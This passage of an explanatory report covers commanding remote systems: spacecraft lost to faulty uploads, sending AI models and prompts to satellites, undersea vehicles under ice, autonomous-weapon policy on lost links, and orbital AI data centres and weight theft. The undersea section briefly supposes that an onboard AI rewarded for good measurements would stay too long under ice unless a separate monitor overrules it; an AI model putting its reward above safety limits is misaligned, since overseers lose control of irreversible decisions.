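Testing the repair on a ground copy first, as is usual, would have been difficult. Matsumoto reported in 2016 that the project had no test hardware or simulator for this computer, so engineers made all software changes except the simplest on a different computer. The command link carried only 16 bits per second, so sending 1,000 bytes would take more than eight minutes. But the computer's data were already useless, so a failed repair would probably have done little harm as long as the probe could still receive commands.

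### Four craft lost after faulty changes

Voyager 2 recovered after its operators sent it a mistaken command in 2023, but operators lost four other craft after sending commands or settings that contained errors. Authentication can't catch such errors because the messages really do come from the operators.

By November 1982, Viking Lander 1 had been on Mars for more than six years, and its batteries were wearing out. On 19 November, its team sent a new routine for charging them. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that the routine went into memory that already held the directions for aiming the main antenna. The lander's only working receiver also used that antenna.

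The lander had a backup program that would switch on its transmitter after about two months without a command, but the program also depended on the misdirected antenna. Controllers tried to restore contact for months, sending 312 commands in one session. They never detected another signal, so they could not rule out other faults.

Controllers normally checked the bits of each command before transmission. This could confirm that the ground station had the right numbers, but not that their destination in the lander's memory was free. Controllers did not compare the destination with an up-to-date map of the memory.

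In 1988, the Soviet Union lost its Phobos 1 probe on the way to Mars. According to *Phobos 1 lost*, an entry on the history website theLogBook.com, a typing error in one line changed a routine command into an order to shut down attitude control. The probe tumbled and could no longer point its antenna at Earth. The entry does not describe the controllers' procedures, but evidently there was no effective check of the exact text before transmission. Running that text in a simulator should have exposed the shutdown. Requiring two separate commands to turn off attitude control would also have protected against a single typing error.

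The loss of the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in 2006 began with an attempt to correct a harmless inconsistency between its two control systems, which were supposed to hold identical settings. In September 2005, operators updated an antenna angle for emergencies on both systems but entered it with slightly different precision. They later noticed the mismatch and sent a correction in June 2006, but to the wrong memory addresses. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), this disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the emergency antenna angle.

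The errors did no apparent harm for five months. On 2 November, a command to move the panels drove one against its mechanical stop. Fault protection treated the panel as stuck and turned the orbiter so that one of its batteries was exposed to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the power software stopped charging it, as if it were overcharged. The other battery could not supply the whole craft, and both probably ran down within 12 hours. The corrupted angle left the antenna pointing away from Earth, so controllers could not see what was happening.

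NASA's review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were "inadequate to catch the errors". They lacked a step to read the memory back after the June correction and compare all of it with what the team intended. An earlier readout had revealed the harmless mismatch, and the team had five months of working contact in which to request another readout. R13 later gave Curiosity a routine that does some of these checks during a hot patch, including checking the memory address and the contents before and after the change.

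The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, 38 days after launch. It had extended a long boom in February, which changed its balance, so it needed new thruster settings. An operator at a support company calculated them with two development tools. The first tool produced some negative numbers that the operator had to make positive when entering them in the second. The operator had never done this job before and had no manual. The operator entered six of the 24 numbers with the wrong sign, according to the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by JAXA, the Japanese space agency.

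The company had a simulator that could have tested the settings, but a spoken request did not make clear that they needed testing. JAXA ordered their transmission on 28 February without confirming that they had been tested.

On 26 March, an unrelated error in Hitomi's estimate of its own motion made the satellite start turning slowly. Its reaction wheels approached their limit, and the software switched to a safe mode that used the thrusters. Because of the faulty settings, the thrusters made the satellite spin faster instead of stopping it. The solar panels and the boom broke off about half an hour later. Signal delay was not to blame, since Hitomi was only about 575 kilometres above Earth and ground stations had received telemetry showing an abnormal orientation three times that morning. Nobody had tested the settings on the simulator, and no rule required JAXA to see the test results before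 the settings were sent.

The faulty settings on Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi caused the most damage after the craft had entered an emergency mode. Engineers learn little by watching normal operations after such a change, so they have to test the emergency mode on the ground copy. A protected set of old emergency settings could have helped Mars Global Surveyor. It would have been a less complete solution for Hitomi, because the old settings did not account for the extended boom. They would presumably still have been safer than the faulty ones, since the thrusters would have fired in roughly the right directions.

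### How long a new AI model takes to send

A learned model can be far larger than a craft's flight software. *Payload Operation Using On-Board Vision Language Model* (2026) describes a model with about 3.8 billion parameters that runs on a computer built for satellites. The model interprets pictures and text, and answers in under two seconds using about 15 watts.

To make such models smaller, engineers store each weight with fewer bits. A model with 4 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up

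4,000,000,000 × 4 bits = 16,000,000,000 bits = 2 GB

Sending time is the number of bits divided by the data rate. The table assumes continuous transmission with no errors and no further compression:

| Data rate to the craft | Curiosity's 22 MB program | A 2 GB model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits per second (Voyager's command link) | 127 days | 32 years |
| 2 kbit/s | 24 hours | 93 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | Under 2 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

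With eight hours of contact a day, the transfer would take 278 days instead of 93. A satellite with a fast link could receive a new model during one pass over a ground station, but a deep-space craft with a slow link may have to keep the model it was launched with. If that model turns out to be unsafe, its operators can restrict it or switch it off long before they can replace it, so they need a simpler program already on board that can take over.

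Checking that the model arrived intact is comparatively easy. The craft can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the whole file, and operators can compare it with that of the version they tested. A match shows that the weights are the same but, like the bit check on Viking, not that they are the right ones to use.

Before activating a new model, operators can have it process stored test pictures and compare its answers with those from the ground copy. The new model can then run in shadow mode, as AFRL's monitors did, while the old model stays in control. This requires storage for both models and enough computing power to run them, at least in turn.

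### Why a small change is hard to check

Operators can save transmission time by sending only part of a model. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, engineers leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. Suppose one layer of the model contains a square table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights. Changing them all requires about 16.8 million numbers. The addition can instead be the product of two narrow tables, one 4,096 × 8 and the other 8 × 4,096:

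2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers

That is 256 times fewer. Adding 10 million numbers for a whole model, at 16 bits each, would mean sending 20 MB, which would take about 22 hours at 2 kbit/s.

The smaller file does not make the change easier to check. When engineers alter a few lines of code, they can usually read them, find which functions use them and concentrate their tests there, though they still test the rest of the system, as Curiosity's team did. They can't narrow their tests this way when they change a weight in a learned model, because the model may use that weight in judging almost every picture.

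Take an invented model with only two weights, which reports a flood whenever

0.6 × darkness + 0.4 × smoothness > 0.5

A simple model might score an area for flooding by adding 0.6 times its darkness to 0.4 times its smoothness. A real flood with a darkness of 0.4 and a smoothness of 0.6 scores only 0.48, so the model misses it. Raising the smoothness weight from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the score to 0.54 and corrects the mistake. But a car park with a darkness of 0.3 and a smoothness of 0.7 now scores 0.53 instead of 0.46, so the model reports a flood there too. The cause is easy to see in this example, but when a model has billions of weights in many layers, engineers generally can't predict from the changed numbers which other answers will change.

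An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old model gets 950 of 1,000 test pictures right and the new one gets 960. The update may have corrected ten mistakes and caused none, or it may have corrected all 50 old mistakes and introduced 40 new ones. Engineers should therefore compare the models picture by picture and look closely at any new error that could endanger the craft.

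A partial update also depends on exactly what is already on board. Holloway and colleagues report that some of Curiosity's hot patches work only with the software version they were written for, and that each patch makes it harder to keep the ground copy identical to the rover's software. Similarly, an addition trained for one version of a model may produce bad answers with another, so the craft should check the original model's fingerprint before applying the addition.

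A runtime monitor still limits the harm a faulty update can do, provided the update leaves the monitor itself unchanged.

### New behaviour from a new prompt

Some models can take on a new task without changes to their software or weights. Operators of the satellite YAM-9 assign one by sending a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. Its developers wrote that giving a satellite a new target used to involve command sequences, rechecking the onboard software and sending new program files. With their system, it "amounts to editing and uploading a new prompt", as ScienceAlert quotes them.

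A 100-word prompt is about 600 bytes and takes less than three seconds to send at 2 kbit/s, compared with 93 days for the 2 GB model. Prompting also lets people who can't write command sequences give the satellite tasks. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) applies the idea to models that inspect other spacecraft.

A prompt can have such a large effect because the model processes it together with each picture. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) describes how the model splits the picture into patches, converts them into units called tokens, and combines these with the prompt's tokens before generating an answer. Changing the prompt therefore changes the calculation for every picture, but the program files and weights stay the same, so a fingerprint check on the software and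 the model would not detect the change.

If a mission counts only new code as a software update, a prompt could bypass the change control board, the independent review, the tests of existing functions and the final certification. Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi show why this is risky, because their operators had changed only the values that existing programs used. A prompt is also harder to check than a thruster setting, because it has no correct sign or permitted range, and a small change in wording can change the model's answers.

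Most of the skipped checks would not take long. At two seconds per picture, one computer could run a new prompt on all 7,960 pictures from YAM-9's ground tests in under four and a half hours. Those pictures would not be enough for every task, though. Testing a prompt for finding railway hubs requires a set of pictures in which people have already marked the hubs and similar places that the model should ignore.

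How much approval a new prompt needs depends on what the model's answers can cause. If the model only labels pictures, one reviewer, a short ground test and a stored copy of the old prompt may be enough. If its answers can fire an engine or determine which data the craft deletes, a new prompt needs the same approval as new flight software. The craft should also drop the new prompt when it enters safe mode, as Curiosity drops its hot patches.

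## Undersea vehicles and unattended polar stations

A research submersible a few kilometres from its ship can be harder to command than a rover on Mars, because seawater absorbs radio. Operators can contact an unattended polar station by satellite in seconds, but nobody can get there to repair it until summer.

### What gets through seawater

Dissolved salt makes seawater conduct electricity, so a radio wave passing through it drives small currents that use up its energy. The wave falls to about 37% of its strength over a distance, in metres, of roughly

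d = 250 / √f

where f is the frequency in hertz. At 1 million hertz, in the AM broadcast band, d is 25 centimetres. Five metres of water is 20 times that, which leaves about two billionths of the original strength. At 10,000 hertz, d is 2.5 metres, and navies use such low frequencies to reach submerged submarines. But they need huge antennas on land and carry very little data, and a small vehicle can't reply on them.

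Small vehicles therefore use acoustic modems, which turn data into sound. Seawater weakens a 10,000-hertz tone by roughly 1 decibel per kilometre and a 100,000-hertz tone by more than 30 (every 10 decibels is a tenfold loss of power). Higher frequencies can carry more data, so designers have to trade range for speed. Echoes from the surface and seabed also blur the signal. The Micro-Modem, a widely used design from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, sends between 80 and about 5,400 bits per second over a few kilometres.

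| Message | At 80 bits per second | At 5,400 bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-byte status report | 3 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 200-byte entry in an AI's decision log | 20 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| One-megabyte sonar picture | 28 hours | 25 minutes |
| 2 GB AI model | 6 years | 34 days |

Operators can use such a link to follow a vehicle's position and health, move a waypoint or order the vehicle to abort its mission. As with a distant spacecraft, they can read an AI's decision log, but they usually have to wait for the sonar images the AI used.

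### Reporting by surfacing

The vehicle has to surface to send anything larger. An underwater glider, which has no propeller and moves by changing its buoyancy, typically spends several hours on each deep dive. At the surface it fixes its position by GPS, which also depends on radio and doesn't work underwater, then sends its data and collects new instructions by satellite. A satellite link of 2,400 bits per second carries 180,000 bytes in ten minutes, or about 900 log entries.

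The diving timetable largely determines how fast people can respond. Suppose a glider dives for 8 hours and surfaces for 10 minutes. If something goes wrong just after it submerges, people find out 8 hours later. If they can't work out an answer within those 10 minutes, it has to wait for the next surfacing:

8 h + 10 min + 8 h = 16 h 10 min

That wait is nearly as long as the one in the earlier Mars example, though the vehicle may be within sight of land. Operators can shorten it by telling the glider to stay at the surface while they think, but the glider then drifts with the current and a ship may hit it. Surfacing more often uses more energy and leaves less time for the survey.

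### The abort chain

Between contacts, a submersible depends on a set of limits that end the mission early, which its engineers call an abort. A typical research vehicle has four:

| Limit | What it catches | Usual response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | The vehicle is sinking or has dived too far | Drive upwards, then drop a weight if that fails |
| Time | The mission has overrun, perhaps because the vehicle is stuck | End the mission and surface |
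| Leak | Water has entered a sealed housing | Drop the weight at once |
| Battery | Too little energy remains to finish safely | Go to a set point for recovery, or surface |

As a last resort, an undersea vehicle can drop a weight and float to the surface. Designers often hold the weight with an electromagnet, so that a power failure releases it without any software. At the surface, the vehicle can signal for help and wait for a ship. Few spacecraft have a safe mode that requires so little, since a floating vehicle needs neither a working motor nor an accurate estimate of its position.

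Like a spacecraft's fault protection, the chain works the same way whether a person or an AI chose the route.

### Why surfacing fails under ice

Dropping its weight saves a vehicle in open water by bringing it to the surface, but under an ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet, the vehicle rises until it hits the ice and is trapped. The ice may be hundreds of metres thick. The vehicle can't use GPS or a satellite link there, and its ship may be too far away to hear its acoustic beacon.

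Ice also changes the cost of a false alarm. Take an invented vehicle whose abort system triggers wrongly once in 500 hours on average. In open water, that wastes perhaps a day. On a 50-hour mission under ice, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − e^(−50/500) ≈ 9.5%

and each one probably means losing the vehicle. Operators therefore have to disable some triggers before the vehicle goes under the ice, or change what they do, much as JPL changes fault protection before a landing. The usual substitute is to turn round and go back to a set point in open water.

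Unlike surfacing, going back requires a working motor, good navigation and enough energy. The energy needed is easy to misjudge. Suppose a vehicle moves through the water at 1 m/s and has battery power for 100,000 seconds, including a reserve of 20,000. If it turns back halfway through the other 80,000 seconds, it should get home with the reserve untouched. But with a current of 0.2 m/s behind it on the way in, it covers 48 kilometres in 40,000 seconds, then needs 60,000 seconds to return against the current and arrives with an empty battery. It would be safer to keep recalculating the energy needed for the return, using the measured current, and to turn the vehicle back at about 38 kilometres.

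### Autosub2 and Ran

Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost Autosub2, a large battery-powered submersible, beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica on 16 February 2005. The vehicle had completed one mission under the shelf but didn't return from the second. Nobody could recover it or the data it had stored.

The official inquiry, reported by Strutt in 2006, could not establish a single cause. The two leading candidates were an abort triggered by a fault in the vehicle's internal network and a loss of electrical power. In open water, either would most likely have brought Autosub2 to the surface for repair. The abort is especially awkward for designers, because it would mean that a safety system contributed to the loss of a vehicle that could still move.

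Even less is known about the loss of Ran, a submersible operated by the University of Gothenburg. In 2022 it surveyed the underside of the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica for 27 days, travelling more than 1,000 kilometres and reaching up to 17 kilometres into the cavity beneath the ice. The team returned with it in January 2024, but after a dive under the same shelf it did not appear at its meeting point. They searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones and found no trace. They could conclude only that something unexpected had happened under the ice and that Ran had been unable to get out.

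When a spacecraft is lost, investigators usually have its telemetry up to the last contact. Ran's last record was still aboard the vehicle, many times farther from the ship than a typical acoustic modem can reach. A vehicle could leave small recorders or relay modems along its route, but each would add cost and could itself fail.

Ran's earlier success was also weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed. By the 3/n rule used above for reviewing pictures, even 20 safe returns in a row are consistent with a loss rate of up to about 15% per mission.

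### Missions that came back

Other vehicles have worked under ice and returned:

| Vehicle | Where and when | Time under ice or on the mission | What the onboard software decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autosub Long Range (Britain) | Filchner-Ronne Ice Shelf, 2018 | 51 hours and 108 kilometres under ice | How to follow a route that people had set |
| Seagliders (University of Washington) | Dotson Ice Shelf, from January 2018 | About a year, with more than a dozen trips under the shelf | How to steer by underwater sound beacons, and when to head out |
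| IceNode prototype (JPL) | Beaufort Sea, March 2024 | A test on a tether, to about 100 metres | Nothing about where to go |

The gliders' year is the most impressive, and it owed a good deal to equipment outside the vehicles. Sound beacons moored in the sea let the gliders work out their position where GPS could not reach, and correct their own estimates if these drifted.

IceNode's mission is still only a plan. JPL wants to release a group of these robots, let currents carry them beneath an ice shelf, and have them float up and grip the ice. They would measure melting for up to a year, then let go, drift out and report by satellite. Because the robots have no propulsion, their software can only choose a depth where the current goes roughly the right way. If it chooses wrong, they have no other way to return.

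On the missions that returned, people made the large decisions beforehand and left narrow ones to the software. A learned model could reasonably do more under ice, such as choosing an interesting patch of the ice base for a second look. It should not control the turn-back limit, because an AI rewarded for good measurements has a reason to stay longer, and staying an hour too long can't be undone. A separate program that tracks the distance home, the ocean current and the remaining charge could overrule the model, as a runtime monitor does on a spacecraft.

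### PLATO and the Antarctic winter

PLATO, short for Plateau Observatory, is a robotic station that tested conditions for astronomy at Dome A, the highest point of the Antarctic plateau. The University of New South Wales in Australia built it. A Chinese expedition hauled it more than 1,000 kilometres inland, set it up in January 2008 and left it to run unattended. The site is about 4,090 metres above sea level, and winter temperatures there approach −80 °C.

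The station occupied two small shipping containers. One held the fuel and several diesel engines, and the other kept the instruments and computers warm. The engines supplied between 0.5 and 1 kilowatt through the winter, and solar panels helped in summer. Two satellite modems carried about 45 megabytes a day. Either of two supervisor computers could run the station, so operators could still control it if the other failed.

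PLATO ran for a little over 200 days in its first year and then stopped, and the next expedition could not reach it until the following January. By mid-2010 its builders had counted more than 730 days of operation, so the duplicate equipment and yearly visits evidently worked well enough.

Unlike Ran's operators, PLATO's could check on the station every day and change a setting within minutes, so T was short for anything that software could fix. It could be most of a year for a broken engine or a leaking pipe. A bad command that stopped the engines in April could also become a hardware problem, because the batteries would run down, with no sunlight to recharge them for months, and the computers would then freeze.

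PLATO's supervisors followed fixed rules, but a station like it could run a learned model. The vision-language model described earlier needs about 15 watts, which is 3% of PLATO's lowest power output. Sending the 2 GB model would take 44 days even if the satellite link carried nothing else, so it would make more sense for a visiting crew to bring it on a disk in summer and test it before leaving.

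Power is a much tighter limit on smaller stations that have only batteries in winter. Running a 15-watt model through 180 days of darkness takes

15 W × 24 h × 180 = 64,800 watt-hours

A lead-acid battery stores about 30 watt-hours per kilogram, and less in the cold, so the model alone would need more than two tonnes of batteries. Running it for one minute in every hour cuts that to about 36 kilograms, if the computer uses almost no power between runs.

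The most likely job for such a model is choosing which data to send. A sky camera that takes a one-megabyte picture every minute produces 1,440 a day, and PLATO's link could carry 45 of them. Operators would normally have little chance to see what the model rejected, but the crew that visits a polar station can collect the disks so that people can check every rejected picture. Few spacecraft allow such a check, although at a polar station it can come up to a year late.

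### Armed vehicles that lose contact

When an armed vehicle loses its link, its software may still be able to choose targets. American policy on this is in Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department now also uses the name Department of War (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive covers armed undersea vehicles but not mines or unarmed vehicles such as Ran.

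The 2023 text contains no separate rule for lost communications. What a weapon may do has to be worked out from the definitions and the general requirements:

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | What follows if the link fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | It may attack a target the operator has already selected, but may not pick another |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in | The operator can no longer step in; only the general limits remain |
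| Autonomous | The weapon | It may continue within its limits |

Under the general limits, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must stop. But a weapon that is still within its time and area doesn't have to stop just because it has lost contact.

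The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the 2023 text replaced, was more explicit. It required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Dropping that sentence had a limited effect, because a weapon that switches to choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode. Under the 2023 text, it therefore generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The 2012 version also allowed exceptions with senior approval. But the department lost a rule that engineers could test directly, by cutting the link in a trial and watching whether the weapon picks a new target. The 2023 text does require designers to guard against failures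 caused by jamming and degraded communications, but only to "acceptable levels".

Another change in 2023 matters more for uncrewed vessels. The 2012 version exempted some supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they protected crewed platforms or installations. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects such as incoming missiles. With nobody aboard, an operator can supervise these weapons only through a communications link. A surface ship may keep a link through a satellite, but a submerged vehicle usually can't, so it is hard to see how an operator could supervise its weapons as the exemption assumes.

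Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, the directive also requires proof that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. For an undersea vehicle, reprogramming would probably happen after it surfaces or returns.

#### Whether the directive has changed since 2023

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum is dated 5 June, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the update was due by 3 September. It was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* was published in the summer, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

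The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the "ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a weapon that is out of contact. A strict reading would make lost communications a central question for the revision, but the memorandum doesn't mention them. It also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, so a supplier could not keep its own remote off switch.

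#### Where critics and defenders disagree

Both sides start from the directive's main requirement, that weapons allow people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the directive does not specify what level is appropriate or who decides. It also objects that the 2023 version removed several references to "control" and still allows senior review to be waived for urgent military need. A defence official told the group that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from judgment, and that removing it was "cleaner".

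Defenders of the directive see its vagueness as deliberate. American diplomats argued in 2016 that the right level of human judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates, Just Security recounts. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the directive never required a "human in the loop" and relied on a rigorous senior review instead. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that the revision seemed designed to bring autonomous weapons into service, and gave the example of Sea Hunter, a prototype submarine-hunting ship that can cross oceans for months without a crew.

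The defenders' case is weakest for weapons that have lost contact with their operators. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard to mean that commanders and operators must keep the ability to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions. Under that reading, a weapon would have to stop selecting targets whenever its link failed, but the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon requires no such link.

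A serious military argument against requiring every weapon to stop when it loses its data link is that an enemy could then defeat it with a jammer. The 2012 rule partly addressed this by letting a weapon finish an attack on a target that a person had chosen. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American drone that carries a warhead, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link.

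Cases are harder when the target changes after a person has chosen it. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The problem would be much worse for an undersea vehicle, which might travel for days before reaching the ship an operator had selected.

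A weapon that stays inside its assigned area can still kill the wrong person there, so limits on area are not enough by themselves. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The American directive also requires senior reviewers to check that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, which adds a safeguard if the review takes place.

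That is hard to confirm from outside. A department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through senior review, according to Human Rights Watch, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The group's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a department memo on AI in January 2026 "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. The directive still contained the requirement, and Just Security treated it as current policy that summer.

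Congress may write some of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would require human judgment, without defining it, and make the department report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Reviewers would have a specific requirement to test if the 2012 sentence on lost communications were restored and extended to supervised weapons that lose contact with their supervisor.

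## AI data centres in orbit and who controls them

An orbital data centre is one or more satellites built to run computing work, such as AI models, for users on Earth. Distance adds little delay for its operators. A radio signal reaches a satellite 500 kilometres overhead in less than 2 milliseconds, and laser links between satellites can relay a command to one that is out of range of every ground station. Almost all the delay in the formula for T is therefore h, the time people take to understand a problem and prepare a response.

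Ordinary flight software, rather than the AI, flies a data-centre satellite and points its solar panels and antennas, so operators can stop the AI and keep the satellite. But any harm from the AI's mistakes falls on its users on Earth, and putting the satellite into safe mode cannot undo it.

Nobody can repair the hardware, either. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives the example of a Meta cluster of 16,384 AI chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. On Earth a technician swaps the faulty part. In orbit a dead chip stays dead, and if 9% of the working chips fail each year, a satellite loses

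1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%

of its computing power in five years. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects operators to accept these losses and launch replacement satellites.

### What has flown and what is planned

Few AI computers are in orbit so far, and most are experimental. In 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip. LaRivee and Petit (2026), in *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, credit Starcloud with being the first to train a large language model in space, late that year. Given the satellite's hardware, the model must have been small. They also report that Axiom Space launched its first data centre nodes in January 2026. According to Forethought, China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese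 company Alibaba.

On 1 October 2026, Google launched a prototype satellite that it had built with the satellite company Planet (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It carries four of Google's own AI chips to test how they cope with radiation, physical stress and extreme temperatures (Xinhua, 2026, *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space*). By the end of the month, one of the chips had returned its first AI response (Beals, 2026, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The response shows that the chip survived the launch, but finding out how quickly such chips fail in orbit will take much longer.

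SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 30 January 2026 it asked the American regulator, the FCC, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC granted most of the request on 25 November, with conditions. The satellites in the constellation, called Starmind, would be 70 to 75 metres in size, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). None appears to be operating yet, and the licence doesn't require one until November 2033. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the later deadlines as 10% of the satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, and reports that the FCC had approved no other company's orbital data centres.

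Whether anyone builds on that scale depends mainly on launch costs. Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would cost about as much as those on Earth if launch prices fell from roughly $1,500 per kilogram to $100, and doesn't expect them to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, reports that researchers question whether operators could cool large data centres in space, and cites a calculation that a single one would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. By Forethought's figures, a radiator at 40 °C sheds 866 watts per square metre, so that area could cool about 170 megawatts of computers. Divided among a thousand satellites, it comes to 200 square metres each, which seems possible for craft of Starmind's size, so cooling is a much stronger objection to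 one giant station than to a constellation.

### Too many satellites to supervise individually

In March, SpaceX answered its critics in a filing to the FCC, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which includes a sample layout of 998,240 satellites. About half would follow orbits that stay in sunlight nearly all the time. Some of these orbits would each hold more than 11,000 satellites in a single ring, spaced about 4 kilometres apart.

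SpaceX's satellites already dodge possible collisions without waiting for human approval. According to Forethought, they make more than 300,000 such manoeuvres a year, or 35 to 40 per satellite. At the same rate, a million satellites would make at least 35 million a year, or more than one per second. No control room could approve each one, however short the signal delay. People can only set the rule in advance, such as how high the risk of a collision must be before a satellite moves. The number of decisions in a large constellation therefore forces people to delegate them, as distance does with a Mars rover.

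The AI also gives too many answers for people to check one at a time, but the same is true in a data centre on Earth.

A constellation makes software changes safer in one respect. An operator with thousands of similar satellites can try an update on ten of them, compare these with the rest for a week, and then decide whether to continue, whereas a team with only one probe has to test the update on an imperfect ground copy. If the operator skips the trial and sends a faulty update to every satellite, it could disable the whole fleet.

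### Harder to steal, easier to destroy

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Security specialists call the unauthorised copying of data out of a system exfiltration. RAND, an American research organisation, published a framework in 2024 that ranks the protection of weights by the attackers it should usually defeat:

| Security level | Attackers it should usually defeat |
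| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies and similar organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these |

Forethought reports that no existing facility reaches SL5. The SL-5 Task Force estimates that reaching it would take at least five years and substantial government support. Physical access and insiders are among the hardest threats to counter.

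Forethought argues that putting a data centre in orbit almost entirely removes physical access to the hardware, because a satellite has no staff or maintenance visits and its designers can leave out docking ports and removable storage. The remaining weak points are mostly on the ground, including the stations that send data up, the control centre, and the factories and suppliers that handle the satellite before launch. In 2022, attackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe through the ground systems of Viasat, a satellite internet company, without touching a satellite.

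The claim about insiders is overstated. Putting the hardware in orbit prevents a technician from stealing a disk, but the engineers who train the model, prepare its updates and manage its keys all work on Earth. RAND's security levels apply to a whole system, so an orbital data centre can't be at SL5 if its control centre is at SL2.

The weights will usually exist on the ground as well, and a thief can choose the easiest copy. Suppose the chance of theft from a company's main site is 10% over some period. A second site on Earth with the same protection and independent risks would raise the chance of losing the weights to

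1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

If the second copy is in orbit instead, with a 1% chance of theft, the total is

1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 10.9%

These figures are invented, but they illustrate that orbit is a safer place for an additional copy. Putting one there reduces the total risk only if the company removes copies on Earth or secures them better than before.

Forethought suggests launching satellites with no model on board, then either training the model in orbit or sending the weights up over an encrypted link. Operators would never need to bring the weights back down. Sending the weights up still leaves a copy on Earth that could be stolen. Training in orbit would avoid this, but the most advanced models are the most worth stealing, and Forethought considers them difficult to train this way because links between satellites are much slower than those inside a data centre.

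Burning up in the atmosphere destroys a retired satellite's copy of the AI model's weights. SpaceX has asked to dispose of some satellites in other ways, and the FCC has postponed its decision on that request, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. If a retired satellite stays in orbit, its operators should erase the weights and any keys that protect them before removing its stored energy, because it can't obey commands afterwards.

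Data centres are easier to destroy in orbit than on the ground, because satellites are easy to observe and can't be hidden behind walls. According to Forethought, an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while replacing a satellite costs a few million. This discourages attacks on one satellite at a time, but a reckless attacker could use debris to threaten many satellites in similar orbits. Jamming is a milder threat. Forethought reports that Iranian jamming in 2026 blocked more than 80% of the data on some Starlink connections, and that SpaceX reduced the losses to around 10% in some areas.

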